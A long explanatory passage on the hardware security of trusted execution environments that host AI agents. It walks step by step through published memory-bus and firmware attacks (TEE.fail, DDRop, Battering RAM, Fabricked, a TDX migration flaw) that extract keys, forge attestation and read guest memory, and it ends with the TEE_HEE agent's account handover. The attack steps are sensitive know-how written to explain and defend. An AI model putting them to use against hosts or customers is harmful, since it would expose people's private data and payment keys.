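Letting the chip make its own keys can remove the chip maker's temptation to keep copies. In one of two methods Flashbots considers, a circuit on the chip turns electrical noise into a random key and writes it to storage that nothing else can write to. Ideally this happens only after the chip reaches its buyer, so nobody in the supply chain has had a chance to read the key.

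The other method uses a physical unclonable function, or PUF. No factory can make two identical chips, and a PUF turns the tiny differences between them into a number that serves as the key. The chip measures its irregularities whenever it needs the key, so it never has to store the key. Measurements vary slightly with conditions, so error-correcting logic ensures that the same number comes out each time. In a good design, an attempt to open the chip and read the irregularities disturbs them and destroys the key. Flashbots recommends combining the two methods so that a thief has to defeat both.

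This would settle the question of what Intel deleted, since there would have been nothing to delete, but it would not stop forged certificates. A verifier cannot tell from the key alone whether it was generated inside a real chip or on a laptop, so someone still has to certify where it came from. If the vendor does the certifying, the forger's five steps still work. Flashbots therefore proposes a public register of chips that independent inspectors have examined.

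### What inspectors can see

The inspectors would look for hardware trojans, circuits that somebody has added or altered to make the chip misbehave. The most reliable method destroys the chip. Technicians grind it away layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout.

In the best-known test of this method, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues had one group make 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips and another group look for them. The searchers found 37, missing three on the 28-nanometer chip and none on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometer chips. But server processors have much smaller features than any of these chips, and the searchers had the original layouts, which vendors don't publish.

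A chip that somebody has ground away is no use to a customer, so inspectors can only test a sample. If 1% of a large batch contains a trojan, the chance that 100 randomly chosen chips are all clean is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and with 300 chips it is about 5%. Those are good odds against a widespread trojan. But if a vendor alters one chip out of 10,000 and sends it to a chosen victim, testing 100 chips has a 1% chance of finding it. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to buyers at random, so that nobody can aim an altered chip at a particular customer.

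Even a small chance of detection might deter a company. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught, *C* the cost to the vendor if it is, and *R* the reward if it isn't. The attack loses money on average when

*p* · *C* > (1 − *p*) · *R*

If a vendor has a 1% chance of being caught and would lose $10 billion if it were, any reward under about $101 million is too small to justify the risk. A vendor acting on a government's orders would also have to weigh the penalties for refusing.

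To check the chips that customers use, inspectors need a method that leaves the chips working. X-ray imaging can show a chip's internal structure. A participant in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, cites Puschner and colleagues' view that this is more promising than grinding chips down. X-ray imaging is currently very expensive and needs a building-sized machine.

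A cheaper technique called IRIS shines infrared light through the back of the chip. The light passes through silicon but not metal, so the image shows roughly where there are no transistors but doesn't show the wiring in the layers above. IRIS could reveal a fairly large addition to the chip. Flashbots calculates that a trojan that waits for a particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors, just to recognize that value, which may be enough to show up in the image.

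IRIS can miss smaller changes. An attacker can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without adding any, and Flashbots thinks such changes may be the hardest to find when they make a PUF's key easier to guess. A trojan that leaks secrets through slight differences in timing can also be very small. IRIS also needs the back of the chip exposed for the picture, which rules out some of the coatings and meshes that protect against physical attack. Adding them after an inspection would keep the next inspector from seeing the chip underneath.

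Photographing a chip cannot reveal some of the vendor's powers over it. A chip whose key Intel has on file looks the same as one whose key Intel deleted. Microcode updates arrive after the chip has left the factory, and the processor loads them again each time it starts, so a chip could pass every inspection and run altered microcode the next day.

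## Attacks on the memory bus: TEE.fail and DDRop

Even a server processor with uncompromised keys and microcode keeps most of its data outside the chip, in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. A technician can put a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its slot, so that all traffic between the processor and the module passes through the board. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used interposers costing about $50 to $1,000 to steal attestation keys, forge quotes and copy the memory of a protected virtual machine.

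### What server processors gave up

SGX in Intel's older consumer processors resisted this kind of attack. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), those processors changed an input to the encryption at every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext (encrypted data). They also tracked the latest version of each block of data, which gave them freshness.

Keeping track of versions takes a lot of memory. Suppose a processor encrypts data in 64-byte blocks and stores with each block an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte authentication code, a keyed checksum that exposes altered data. Those 16 bytes add 25%, or 256 GB on a server with 1 TB of encrypted memory.

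The version numbers are stored in the same memory, so an attacker could restore old ones. The processor therefore needs a second layer of version numbers to protect the first, a third to protect the second, and so on up to a single record that fits on the chip. If each record covers eight records in the layer below, 512 MB needs eight layers and 1 TB needs twelve. Reading one block can require checking a record in every layer.

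Intel left all this out of its server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, a short account of the TEE.fail attack, explain that the aim was to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. AMD's SEV-SNP has no version numbers either. On all these servers the ciphertext depends on just three things:

ciphertext = *E*(key, address, data)

While the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This deterministic encryption helps an attacker who can only read the memory traffic. The encryption also lacks freshness, so an attacker who can interfere with the traffic can put old ciphertext back at its original address, where it decrypts without an error.

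### Zeros, ones, zeros

Suppose a program writes a block of binary zeros to one address, then a block of ones, then zeros again. The table shows what an interposer might record, with made-up ciphertexts.

| Write | Data | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a new input each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000… | 8f21… | 8f21… |
| 2 | ffff… | 3c9a… | d407… |
| 3 | 0000… | 8f21… | 61be… |

With deterministic encryption, an observer without the key can see that the first and third blocks are equal. Chuang and colleagues use the same sequence to show that TDX encrypts memory deterministically.

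Knowing that two blocks are equal can reveal their contents if the observer also knows what the program wrote the first time. For example, if the program always clears that memory when it starts, the observer can read 8f21… as "zeros" from then on. When a block can have only a few possible values, the observer can soon compile a dictionary of all of them. If an agent keeps a field that is either "approve" or "reject", two entries are enough to read every decision it makes.

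A long random key stored in memory is safe from this attack because nobody can compile a dictionary of 2²⁵⁶ entries. The key becomes vulnerable when a program splits it, or a number that reveals it, into small pieces during a calculation.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Earlier attacks on the memory bus looked expensive, but later ones cost far less. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues read the addresses that an enclave used, which the processor sent unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues note that Lee, Jung and colleagues estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

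| Attack | Published | Memory | Cost of parts | What the interposer does | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | autumn 2025 | DDR4 | under $1,000 | listens | SGX |
| Battering RAM | autumn 2025 | DDR4 | about $50 | redirects addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | under $1,000 | listens | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | discards writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

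DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and TDX servers use DDR5.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which Intel describes as the dictionary method applied to SGX. They slowed the memory traffic so that old second-hand equipment could keep up with it, and extracted an attestation key in about 45 minutes, according to *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They used that key to forge quotes on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, and so obtained the keys to data that customers believed was private.

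Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses point to the same memory location. The processor protects one address, but the attacker can use the other. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the researchers captured ciphertext from a victim's enclave and replayed it into their own enclave, which decrypted it.

The researchers attacked AMD's attestation in a similar way. They recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine as it started, then started a malicious one and replaced its measurement with the recorded one. AMD's Secure Processor decrypted the recorded measurement, which was valid, and signed a report that gave the malicious machine the legitimate one's measurement.

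### Reading a key from one signature

TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the memory used in the newest servers. Chuang and colleagues built the interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a platform operator already has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes this requirement and describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

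The operating system matters because the interposer captures only a small part of the traffic. A server needs at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, which gives DDR5 systems 16 channels, and the interposer records only one. Chuang and colleagues worked out which addresses used which channel, then changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on the recorded channel. They also repeatedly emptied the processor's caches, since data in a cache doesn't appear on the bus, and controlled the enclave's execution to know which step each recording belonged to.

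Their target was the Intel enclave that holds the server's certifying key, the one that vouches for attestation keys. It signs with ECDSA. Part of the work is to multiply a fixed point on an elliptic curve by *k*, the signature's random number, and programs usually speed this up with a table:

1. The program calculates a few small multiples of the point and stores them in the table.
2. It cuts *k* into short chunks. With chunks of four bits, a 256-bit *k* gives 64 chunks, and the table has 16 entries.
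3. For each chunk, it fetches the matching entry and adds it to a running result.

Well-written code takes the same time to do the third step for every entry, so timing it reveals nothing. But the fetched entry still passes through memory, and different entries have different ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the table's entries and matched each fetched entry against it. Each match gave them one chunk of *k*.

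With *k*, the private key follows from the formula given earlier for EntrySign:

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) · *r*⁻¹ mod *n*

One signature was enough to recover the real key. The real numbers have up to 78 digits, but small ones show how the calculation works. Let *n* = 23, with a signature where *h* = 10, *r* = 4 and *s* = 3, and suppose the interposer has revealed that *k* = 5. Then *s* · *k* − *h* = 15 − 10 = 5. The inverse of *r* is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Multiplying 5 by 6 gives 30, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the private key *d* is 7.

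AMD had already tried to stop attacks of this kind on its newest processors with a feature called ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature doesn't stop an attacker from reading encrypted data on the wires of the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding available, even though OpenSSL's signing code was written to run in constant time.

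### Forged quotes and a borrowed GPU

Chuang and colleagues could use a server's certifying key to carry out the laptop forgery described earlier for a dishonest vendor. The key came from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status, so even a verifier who required the latest firmware would have accepted the forgery.

Someone who stole the signing key could sign any attestation data, including a measurement that no program could realistically have. A measurement is a hash, and the chance that a program's hash would spell out a chosen English sentence is negligible. *Poster* shows a forged attestation that reads "I am a 1000% Real Genuine TDX CVM" (confidential virtual machine). Its signature is valid because the signature check doesn't test whether the code exists. A verifier with a list of approved measurements would still reject it, so a thief would copy a measurement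 from the list.

The forgery also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, although the researchers stole no key from NVIDIA. Large AI models run mostly on GPUs (graphics processors), and NVIDIA's GPUs for confidential computing produce their own signed evidence. That evidence shows that a genuine GPU is in the right mode, but not that this GPU is handling the customer's data. To confirm that, the customer relies on the virtual machine that uses the GPU, and therefore on the processor's quote.

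An operator who can fake the processor's quote can use an attestation from a GPU in any computer. Chuang and colleagues did this with a relay attack, presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They tested two applications that used Phala's dstack software, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A user who checked all the evidence before typing a question would have had no warning that the operator could read the question.

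Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have stopped the attack on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million. Secret shares one master key among the enclaves of all its participants. Chuang and colleagues obtained it without using the certifying key, by reading a private key directly from Secret's enclave on one machine. On BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX, they showed that an operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

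An agent has little chance of noticing TEE.fail, because the interposer only reads. The interposer does slow the memory, but this is an ambiguous clue at best, and DDRop removed the slowdown.

### Making a write disappear

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, presented an interposer that runs at DDR5's full speed and takes minutes to install. It cannot redirect addresses as Battering RAM did, because DDR5 sends its commands in a different format that makes the trick impractical. It exploits the way the memory handles errors instead:

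1. The processor sends a write command, which includes a parity bit, an extra bit for detecting garbled commands.
2. The interposer disturbs the command so that the parity is wrong.
3. The memory module discards the command and sends an alert.
4. The interposer blocks the alert, so the processor carries on as if the write had succeeded.

The old data remains in memory and still decrypts correctly. Suppose an agent's remaining budget falls from $500 to $20 and the interposer discards that write. Once the new figure has left the processor's cache, the agent will read $500 again. This attack rolls back memory without a restart, and it can affect a single block while the rest of memory stays current.

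De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to take control of TDX's page tables. A page table records where each part of a virtual machine's data is stored in physical memory. An operator who could edit one could point a virtual machine at somebody else's data, so TDX encrypts the tables and lets only the TDX module change them.

When the module sets up a new page table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps its old ciphertext, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt into page-table entries of their choice. The attacker's own virtual machine can then map its memory to any physical address on the server. This step worked every time, and it doesn't require a bug in the victim's software.

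DDRop is less severe on AMD's SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that it can also interfere with protected virtual machines there, but they describe forged attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also calls the impact on SEV-SNP more limited.

### Copied and put back

The most important result for detection concerns a victim that was already running. TDX has a debug mode in which the hypervisor may read a virtual machine's memory, so that developers can find faults. A flag in the virtual machine's control data turns it on, and a production machine has it off. The attack goes like this:

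1. The attacker keeps a copy of the ciphertext of the victim's control data.
2. The attacker's virtual machine writes over the part that contains the debug flag. It encrypts with a different key from the victim's, so the new data decrypts to random noise, and the flag has a 50% chance of being on.
3. If the flag is off, the attacker tries again. The chance of success within *m* independent attempts is 1 − 0.5^*m*, or about 97% for five.
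4. The hypervisor uses Intel's own debug interface to copy the victim's memory unencrypted.
5. The attacker puts the original ciphertext back.

The victim then continues with no sign of what happened. Its control data is bit for bit the same as before, so it will behave as it would have without the attack. Hohl's comparison with a reference state, which sometimes catches a host that alters an agent, would find no difference because the attacker has undone the change.

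A remote verifier does no better, because quotes from before and after the attack both accurately show the right measurement and debug mode off. A quote made while the flag was on might have exposed the attack, but the operator could keep the virtual machine paused until step 5 is complete. The only sign would then be a gap in time, which is as ambiguous as a late heartbeat.

The agent could test for missing writes by storing random numbers and reading them back. It would find nothing wrong, because the writes that DDRop discarded were the ones that set up a page table for a different virtual machine, and the attack need not discard any of the victim's writes.

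So an agent in a TDX virtual machine could have all its secrets copied while every check that it or its owner could run returned the correct result.

This attack works only in TDX's default setting, logical integrity. A second attack also works in the stricter setting, cryptographic integrity. The attacker starts a rogue virtual machine containing a back door and uses the doctored page table to reach that machine's control data. This time the key is correct, so the attacker can write exactly what they want, and they replace the machine's measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the rogue machine requests a report, the TDX module returns a valid one containing the false measurement.

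If the rogue machine carried the measurement of the bank's agent, the bank would send it the payment key. Nobody has stolen an attestation key in this case, so Intel has no leaked key to revoke. The signature comes from genuine hardware on an up-to-date system.

### "Out of scope"

Neither vendor plans to fix the problem on current processors. AMD announces no mitigations for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to the company's earlier statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, which declared physical attacks of this type out of scope. According to SC Media, both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

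The researchers reply that physical access is easier to get than the vendors imply. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM team argues that a short visit by a rogue cloud employee, a data center technician or a police officer could be enough. Someone could also tamper with the memory modules during manufacture or shipping. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that DDRop needs only one visit, and the attacker does the rest in software. They also point out that cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the companies themselves.

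The vendors are consistent, since AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP lists the exclusion of physical attacks. But the exclusion is large, because it means a TEE protects an agent from the operator's software and remote administrators, but not from an operator willing to send someone to the server room. A customer of a big cloud company might accept that, because the company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose.

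The exclusion makes much less sense on a blockchain network that anyone may join with their own server. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a gap between the conditions TEEs were designed for, a data center whose operator provides the physical security, and the way people use them, which is often to avoid trusting the operator. Somebody with a server at home has unlimited physical access to it, and the price of an interposer is small compared with what a network like Secret protects. (Other attacks on TEEs need no physical access at all.)

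### Startup checks and integrity modes

BadRAM, a 2024 attack from some of the same researchers as Battering RAM, also made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a search for such duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM evades the search because its interposer creates duplicates only after the search is over. On their website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers write that the interposer later turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch".

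Repeating the search for duplicate addresses while the server runs would make the attack harder, but the interposer's owner can switch the interposer off during each search, much as Blue Pill's Blue Chicken countermeasure removed the hypervisor during timing tests. The search would also miss DDRop, which creates no duplicate addresses, and TEE.fail, which changes nothing.

Cryptographic integrity is a better remedy. In this mode, the processor uses the virtual machine's key to calculate an authentication code for each block of memory and stores the code with the block. If an attacker writes to a victim's memory with another key, the code will be wrong and the processor will reject the block. This prevents the debug-mode attack, so a customer who has the choice should prefer a server with this mode on.

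It doesn't prevent the replay of old data, though. An old block returned with its old authentication code still passes, because the code shows which key produced the data but not when. For the same reason, attackers can still tamper with a virtual machine of their own and forge its measurement. The mode therefore helps an agent that is already running more than it helps a bank decide whether a remote agent is genuine. It doesn't stop TEE.fail either, because an authentication code can expose altered data but can't hide that two ciphertexts are equal.

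Programmers can prevent repeated writes of the same value from producing the same ciphertext. Before each write of a sensitive value *x* to memory, a program can choose a new random number *m* and store *x* ⊕ *m* and *m* separately, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. This is practical for a small cryptographic library, but hardly for a whole operating system and a language model, and it does not protect against a discarded write.

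A full repair needs new hardware. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, and they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Computer architects have proposed ways to get freshness with less overhead than many layers of version numbers, such as counters that the processor and the memory module both advance with every transfer, but this would require changes to both components. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware as unrealistic as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects have instead begun checking whether a server is in a secure data center before they trust its quotes.

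## Fabricked: an attack through the operator's boot firmware

Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that became public in April 2026, requires no visit to the server, unlike installing an interposer. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde carry out the attack entirely through software that a platform operator already controls: the hypervisor and the boot firmware (also called UEFI or BIOS), which prepares the hardware when a server starts. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP was supposed to stop this attack.

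### An ownership table and the route to it

SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine, called a guest. Encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from overwriting that memory, so AMD also uses the Reverse Map Table. The table has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, which records who owns the page and what they may do with it. The processor checks this table before every write, including writes by the hypervisor (Dohrmann, 2024, *All Your Secrets Belong To Us*). The table sits in ordinary memory, so some of its entries protect the pages that hold the table itself.

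Until SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor can write to that part of memory freely. Then the AMD Secure Processor, which also signs attestation reports, fills in the table and closes it to the hypervisor. The Secure Processor runs only AMD-signed firmware.

The Secure Processor's writes must cross the Infinity Fabric, a network on the chip that connects the processor cores, the memory and devices such as USB controllers. Memory and devices share one range of addresses, and two lists of rules determine where each request goes. The Secure Processor sets the memory rules, and the boot firmware can't change them. The boot firmware sets the device rules, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. It should then request that the Secure Processor lock the device rules too.

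Schlüter and colleagues found two faults in this arrangement. The Secure Processor never checked that the device rules were locked. And if a device rule overlapped with a memory rule, the fabric sent the Secure Processor's memory requests to the device.

### Writes that never arrive

The attack goes as follows:

1. The operator installs boot firmware that doesn't ask for the lock. (Leaving out only that request made the test server restart. Leaving out the message that startup was complete as well solved the problem.)
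2. The hypervisor adds a device rule that covers the table's addresses and points to a place where no device answers.
3. The hypervisor tells the Secure Processor to start SEV-SNP. The Secure Processor writes the protective entries, and the fabric discards them.
4. The Secure Processor reports success, and the hypervisor puts the old routing rules back.

The table now holds whatever was in that memory before. If the memory was blank, the table is all zeros, but the hypervisor can also put entries there beforehand that let it write to the table. It can then change the owner of any page on the server.

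The Secure Processor had a check against similar attacks, which made sure that the table's addresses belonged to memory and not to a device. But the check used the processor's own address map, which didn't include the hypervisor's new rule.

### Debug access and forged reports

SEV-SNP has a debug mode similar to TDX's, and a flag in each guest's control page turns it on. The Secure Processor encrypts this page, but only the ownership table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it. Schlüter and colleagues waited until a guest had passed attestation, then overwrote the 16 bytes that contain the flag. As in DDRop, the new data decrypted to random bits, so the flag had a 50% chance of being on. They repeated the overwrite until it was, which took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 runs. The hypervisor could then have the Secure Processor decrypt or change any of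 the guest's memory.

To forge the report, the researchers started a harmless virtual machine and saved its encrypted measurement. They then started a different image and replaced its measurement with the saved one just before it requested a report. Every time, the Secure Processor signed a report that described the harmless image. To do this with the bank's agent, an operator would need to run the approved version once, save its measurement, and then run their own version to collect the payment key.

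### What the guest could have noticed

The operator corrupts the table before the guest exists, so the guest's first chance to detect the attack is its own attestation report. In the debug attack, that report accurately shows that the code is right and debug mode is still off. In the forgery, the report is false, but the guest is the operator's own program and won't reveal the forgery.

According to Schlüter and colleagues, the guest can't detect the failed attempts to turn on the debug flag or the successful one. The guest could later request another report, which would include the flag. But the request has to pass through the hypervisor, which could restore the original flag before forwarding it.

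Unlike the guest, the Secure Processor could have read the table back after writing it, but the operator can interfere with that check too. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a later attack, Mior, in which an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers sent the writes to a graphics card's memory. The team believes that the Secure Processor does read the values back, and the card could return them. Startup finished without errors, and the debug attack then worked in all 1,000 attempts. The Secure Processor had much the same problem as an agent on an ordinary host, because its evidence reached it by a route that the operator had configured.

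### AMD's fix and the version in a report

Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for older generations. Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers were presumably vulnerable too, since AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for them, although its summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products".

| EPYC series | Generation | Fix released | Lowest safe SNP firmware version |
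|---|---|---|---|
| 7003 | Zen 3 | December 2, 2025 | 29, and a separate mitigation bit |
| 8004, 9004 | Zen 4 | December 15, 2025 | 28 |
| 9005 | Zen 5 | November 26, 2025 | 5 |

AMD scored the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity, counting a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality. The confidentiality rating is hard to explain, because the researchers could decrypt a guest's memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list both.

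AMD describes the flaw as a missing check of the lock. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other fault, that device rules take priority over memory rules, was a hardware mistake or intentional.

A verifier can compare the version in an attestation report with the table. The operator can't fake a higher version, because the Secure Processor's signing key depends on its firmware version, and old firmware can't derive the key for a newer version. A high enough version therefore shows that the Secure Processor had the fix when it signed.

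The version doesn't cover the boot firmware, which AMD doesn't verify. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, but SEV-SNP doesn't take this into account, and large cloud companies often have their own motherboards. A customer can't choose the boot firmware or check what it does, and has to rely on the Secure Processor to catch any misconfiguration.

The Secure Processor has so far failed to stop several attacks. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already described one on all three generations that also corrupted the ownership table. XCA, the ETH Zurich researchers' website on attacks of this family, describes two more. *BreakFAST* (2026) tricks the Secure Processor into changing protected settings on the hypervisor's behalf. In *Staleus* (2026), the hypervisor makes the Secure Processor work from out-of-date copies of data. Both need control of only the hypervisor and led to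 debug access.

AMD had known about BreakFAST since September 2025, but it stayed secret until May 12, 2026. A bank that checked for the Fabricked fix in April could not have known to check for the BreakFAST fix as well.

### BadAML

An operating system has to find out what hardware it is running on, so the hypervisor gives each guest a set of tables in a format called ACPI. These tables can contain small programs, written in ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the guest's kernel runs and which can read and write memory. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack in which a malicious host supplies AML that makes the guest's kernel overwrite part of itself with the host's code.

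Memory encryption doesn't help, because the kernel is allowed to write to its own memory. Attestation doesn't help either, because the tables arrive through a channel that the measurement doesn't cover. The attack works on Linux and Windows and doesn't depend on the make of processor.

But the guest runs the malicious program itself, so unlike a victim of Fabricked, it has a chance to stop the attack. A guest keeps its code and private data in encrypted memory and uses unencrypted memory to communicate with devices. Takekoshi and colleagues changed the kernel so that AML could access only the unencrypted memory. In tests on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, this stopped the attack and legitimate AML kept working. Each memory access by AML took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but AML makes few of them, mostly at startup.

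If the measurement covers the kernel, a verifier can require a kernel with this protection. The protection has been slow to spread. The attack dates from 2024, but Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, a 2026 advisory, lists a confidential computing product that was still vulnerable. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), a proposed patch for Linux, applies the same rule about encrypted memory.

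Takekoshi and colleagues question the seemingly simpler option of including the tables in the measurement: who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud, and how? They had raised a similar problem in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024) about the proprietary firmware that cloud companies supply for confidential virtual machines. If customers can't read that firmware, they can use its hash only to check that it hasn't changed since last time.

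### A migration that never finishes

A flaw in Intel's TDX allowed the same kind of debug access through live migration. Swidowski and colleagues at Google, who had TDX source code from Intel, explain it in detail.

A TDX virtual machine may be migratable or debuggable, but not both. When one arrives from another server, the TDX module imports its settings in batches, checks each setting as it comes in, and can pause between batches to let the hypervisor deal with an interrupt. The attack takes place during a pause:

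1. The hypervisor floods the processor with interrupts, so that the import pauses after the module has checked the debug setting.
2. It then calls the function for creating a new virtual machine. It asks for debug mode to be on and deliberately gives an invalid value for a later setting.
3. The function turns on debug mode, reaches the invalid value and returns an error, without undoing the change.
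4. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module doesn't check the debug setting again.
5. The hypervisor reads the migration key, which debug mode allows, and uses it to decrypt the virtual machine's memory.

The operator needs only one server, because it can start a migration from that server to itself and never finish it. The original virtual machine keeps running, with debug mode off, while the operator reads its memory through the unfinished migration. The guest doesn't detect this, and any quote it requests will be accurate. Google's researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, point out that a migration can happen at any time in a virtual machine's life, so the operator can wait until the owner has checked the quote and sent the secrets.

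The quote does, however, show whether a virtual machine is migratable, and only migratable ones were vulnerable. A customer who refused to allow migration was protected from the flaw even without knowing about it. Swidowski and colleagues recommend checking whether a machine is migratable until the fix is everywhere.

Intel (2026) rated the flaw 8.4 out of 10 for severity. An earlier four-month review by Microsoft and Intel had also covered live migration and examined 29 possible lines of attack, but the flaw was still present when Google's team looked in 2025.

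Nobody has published an attack like Fabricked on TDX, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Intel uses its own signed code to check what the boot firmware has done, but Schlüter and colleagues couldn't analyze that code because Intel hasn't documented it, and Swidowski and colleagues couldn't review its source.

### Patches and old quotes

Fixes now exist for Fabricked, BadAML and the migration flaw, but the operator still chooses the boot firmware, supplies the guest's hardware tables and decides when to pause or move the guest. The operator can also put an interposer on the memory bus, and the vendor can sign new microcode. A patch blocks one way of abusing these powers, but someone may find another. In August 2026 Google Cloud announced fixes for several more TDX flaws, some of which could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a guest's memory.

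A patch also can't repair a quote from before it existed. Suppose the bank accepted a quote on October 1, 2025, from an AMD server with the newest firmware available. Every check passed, and the server was vulnerable to Fabricked. It would have produced the same quote whether or not the operator went on to read the agent's memory. If the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is dishonest, and a chance *q* that a dishonest operator knew of the flaw and used it, the chance that somebody read the agent's memory this way is

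0.10 × *q*

Before the disclosure, the bank would have assumed that *q* was practically zero. If it now estimates *q* at 20%, the answer is 2%, and rechecking the old quote won't lower that answer.

The way companies disclose these flaws increases *q*. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though the providers are the potential attackers. AMD released its first Fabricked fix 139 days before it published the bulletin. During that time an operator could have compared the old and new firmware to see what had changed, while customers had no minimum version to ask for. Intel released its TDX fixes between September and December 2025, but planned to wait until after the disclosure on February 10, 2026 to start the process that lets verifiers identify unpatched servers.

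Google says it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the TDX flaws against its customers. Since Google did the checking, this is more reassuring to customers worried about outside attackers than to those who want protection from Google itself.

A new quote from a patched server doesn't prove that the old agent is intact either. The processor measures a virtual machine when it starts, so one that has been running since before the patch could have altered memory and still show the right measurement. The bank should start a fresh copy of the agent on the patched server, give it a new payment key and cancel the old one. Any private mail that the agent read in October may already have been exposed, and these steps can't undo that.

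## TEE_HEE: an AI agent that holds its own passwords

People have put real AI agents in TEEs. On October 29, 2024, members of the AI company Nous Research and of Teleport, a project at Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE. They ran the agent in an Intel TDX virtual machine and gave it sole control of an Ethereum wallet and an X account. They wanted to show the public that no human was writing its posts.

People had good reason to doubt that an AI account ran without human help. The best-known one at the time, Truth Terminal, relied on people to copy the model's text and post it. Nous Research compared such accounts to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Developers who promise not to interfere can't prove that they have forgotten a password or kept no copy of it. Reading the posts doesn't help either, since ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, found that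 TEE_HEE's account looked much like other AI accounts that post nonsense.

Members of the Teleport team had already used TEEs to share accounts. *TEE-enabled Social Games* (Sun, MacArthur and colleagues) describes a livestreamed magic show in which audience volunteers lent out their Twitter accounts, which then all posted together. TEE_HEE needed something stronger, because the original owners had to lose access.

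### Handing over the account

The wallet was easy. Whoever has an Ethereum private key controls the money, so the program generated a key inside the virtual machine and never sent it out. The Twitter account was harder, because humans had set it up and knew its first password. The handover went like this:

1. A developer gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a service that allows accounts with no recovery option.
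2. The program checked that there was no recovery option, made up a new password and switched the email account to it.
3. It logged in to Twitter through a browser inside the virtual machine and changed that password too.
4. It linked the Twitter account to the email account, deleted any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
5. It issued itself an access token for reading and posting without the browser.

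Each deletion removed a way to get back into the account. A developer with a linked phone number could have reset the password, and a connected app could have kept posting without the password. After the handover, the agent posted every 30 minutes.

### What an observer could check

The program requested a quote immediately after changing the password and put the account's username in the part of the quote reserved for the program's own data. A genuine quote with that username therefore meant the measured program had completed the takeover. The quote also contained the measurement of the virtual machine, the state of its firmware and a chain of signatures ending at Intel.

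The virtual machine ran on Phala's dstack software. Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* explains how to check the quote. Besides the measurement taken at launch, TDX has four registers that log what the machine loads afterward. Each new entry changes the register's value:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new entry)

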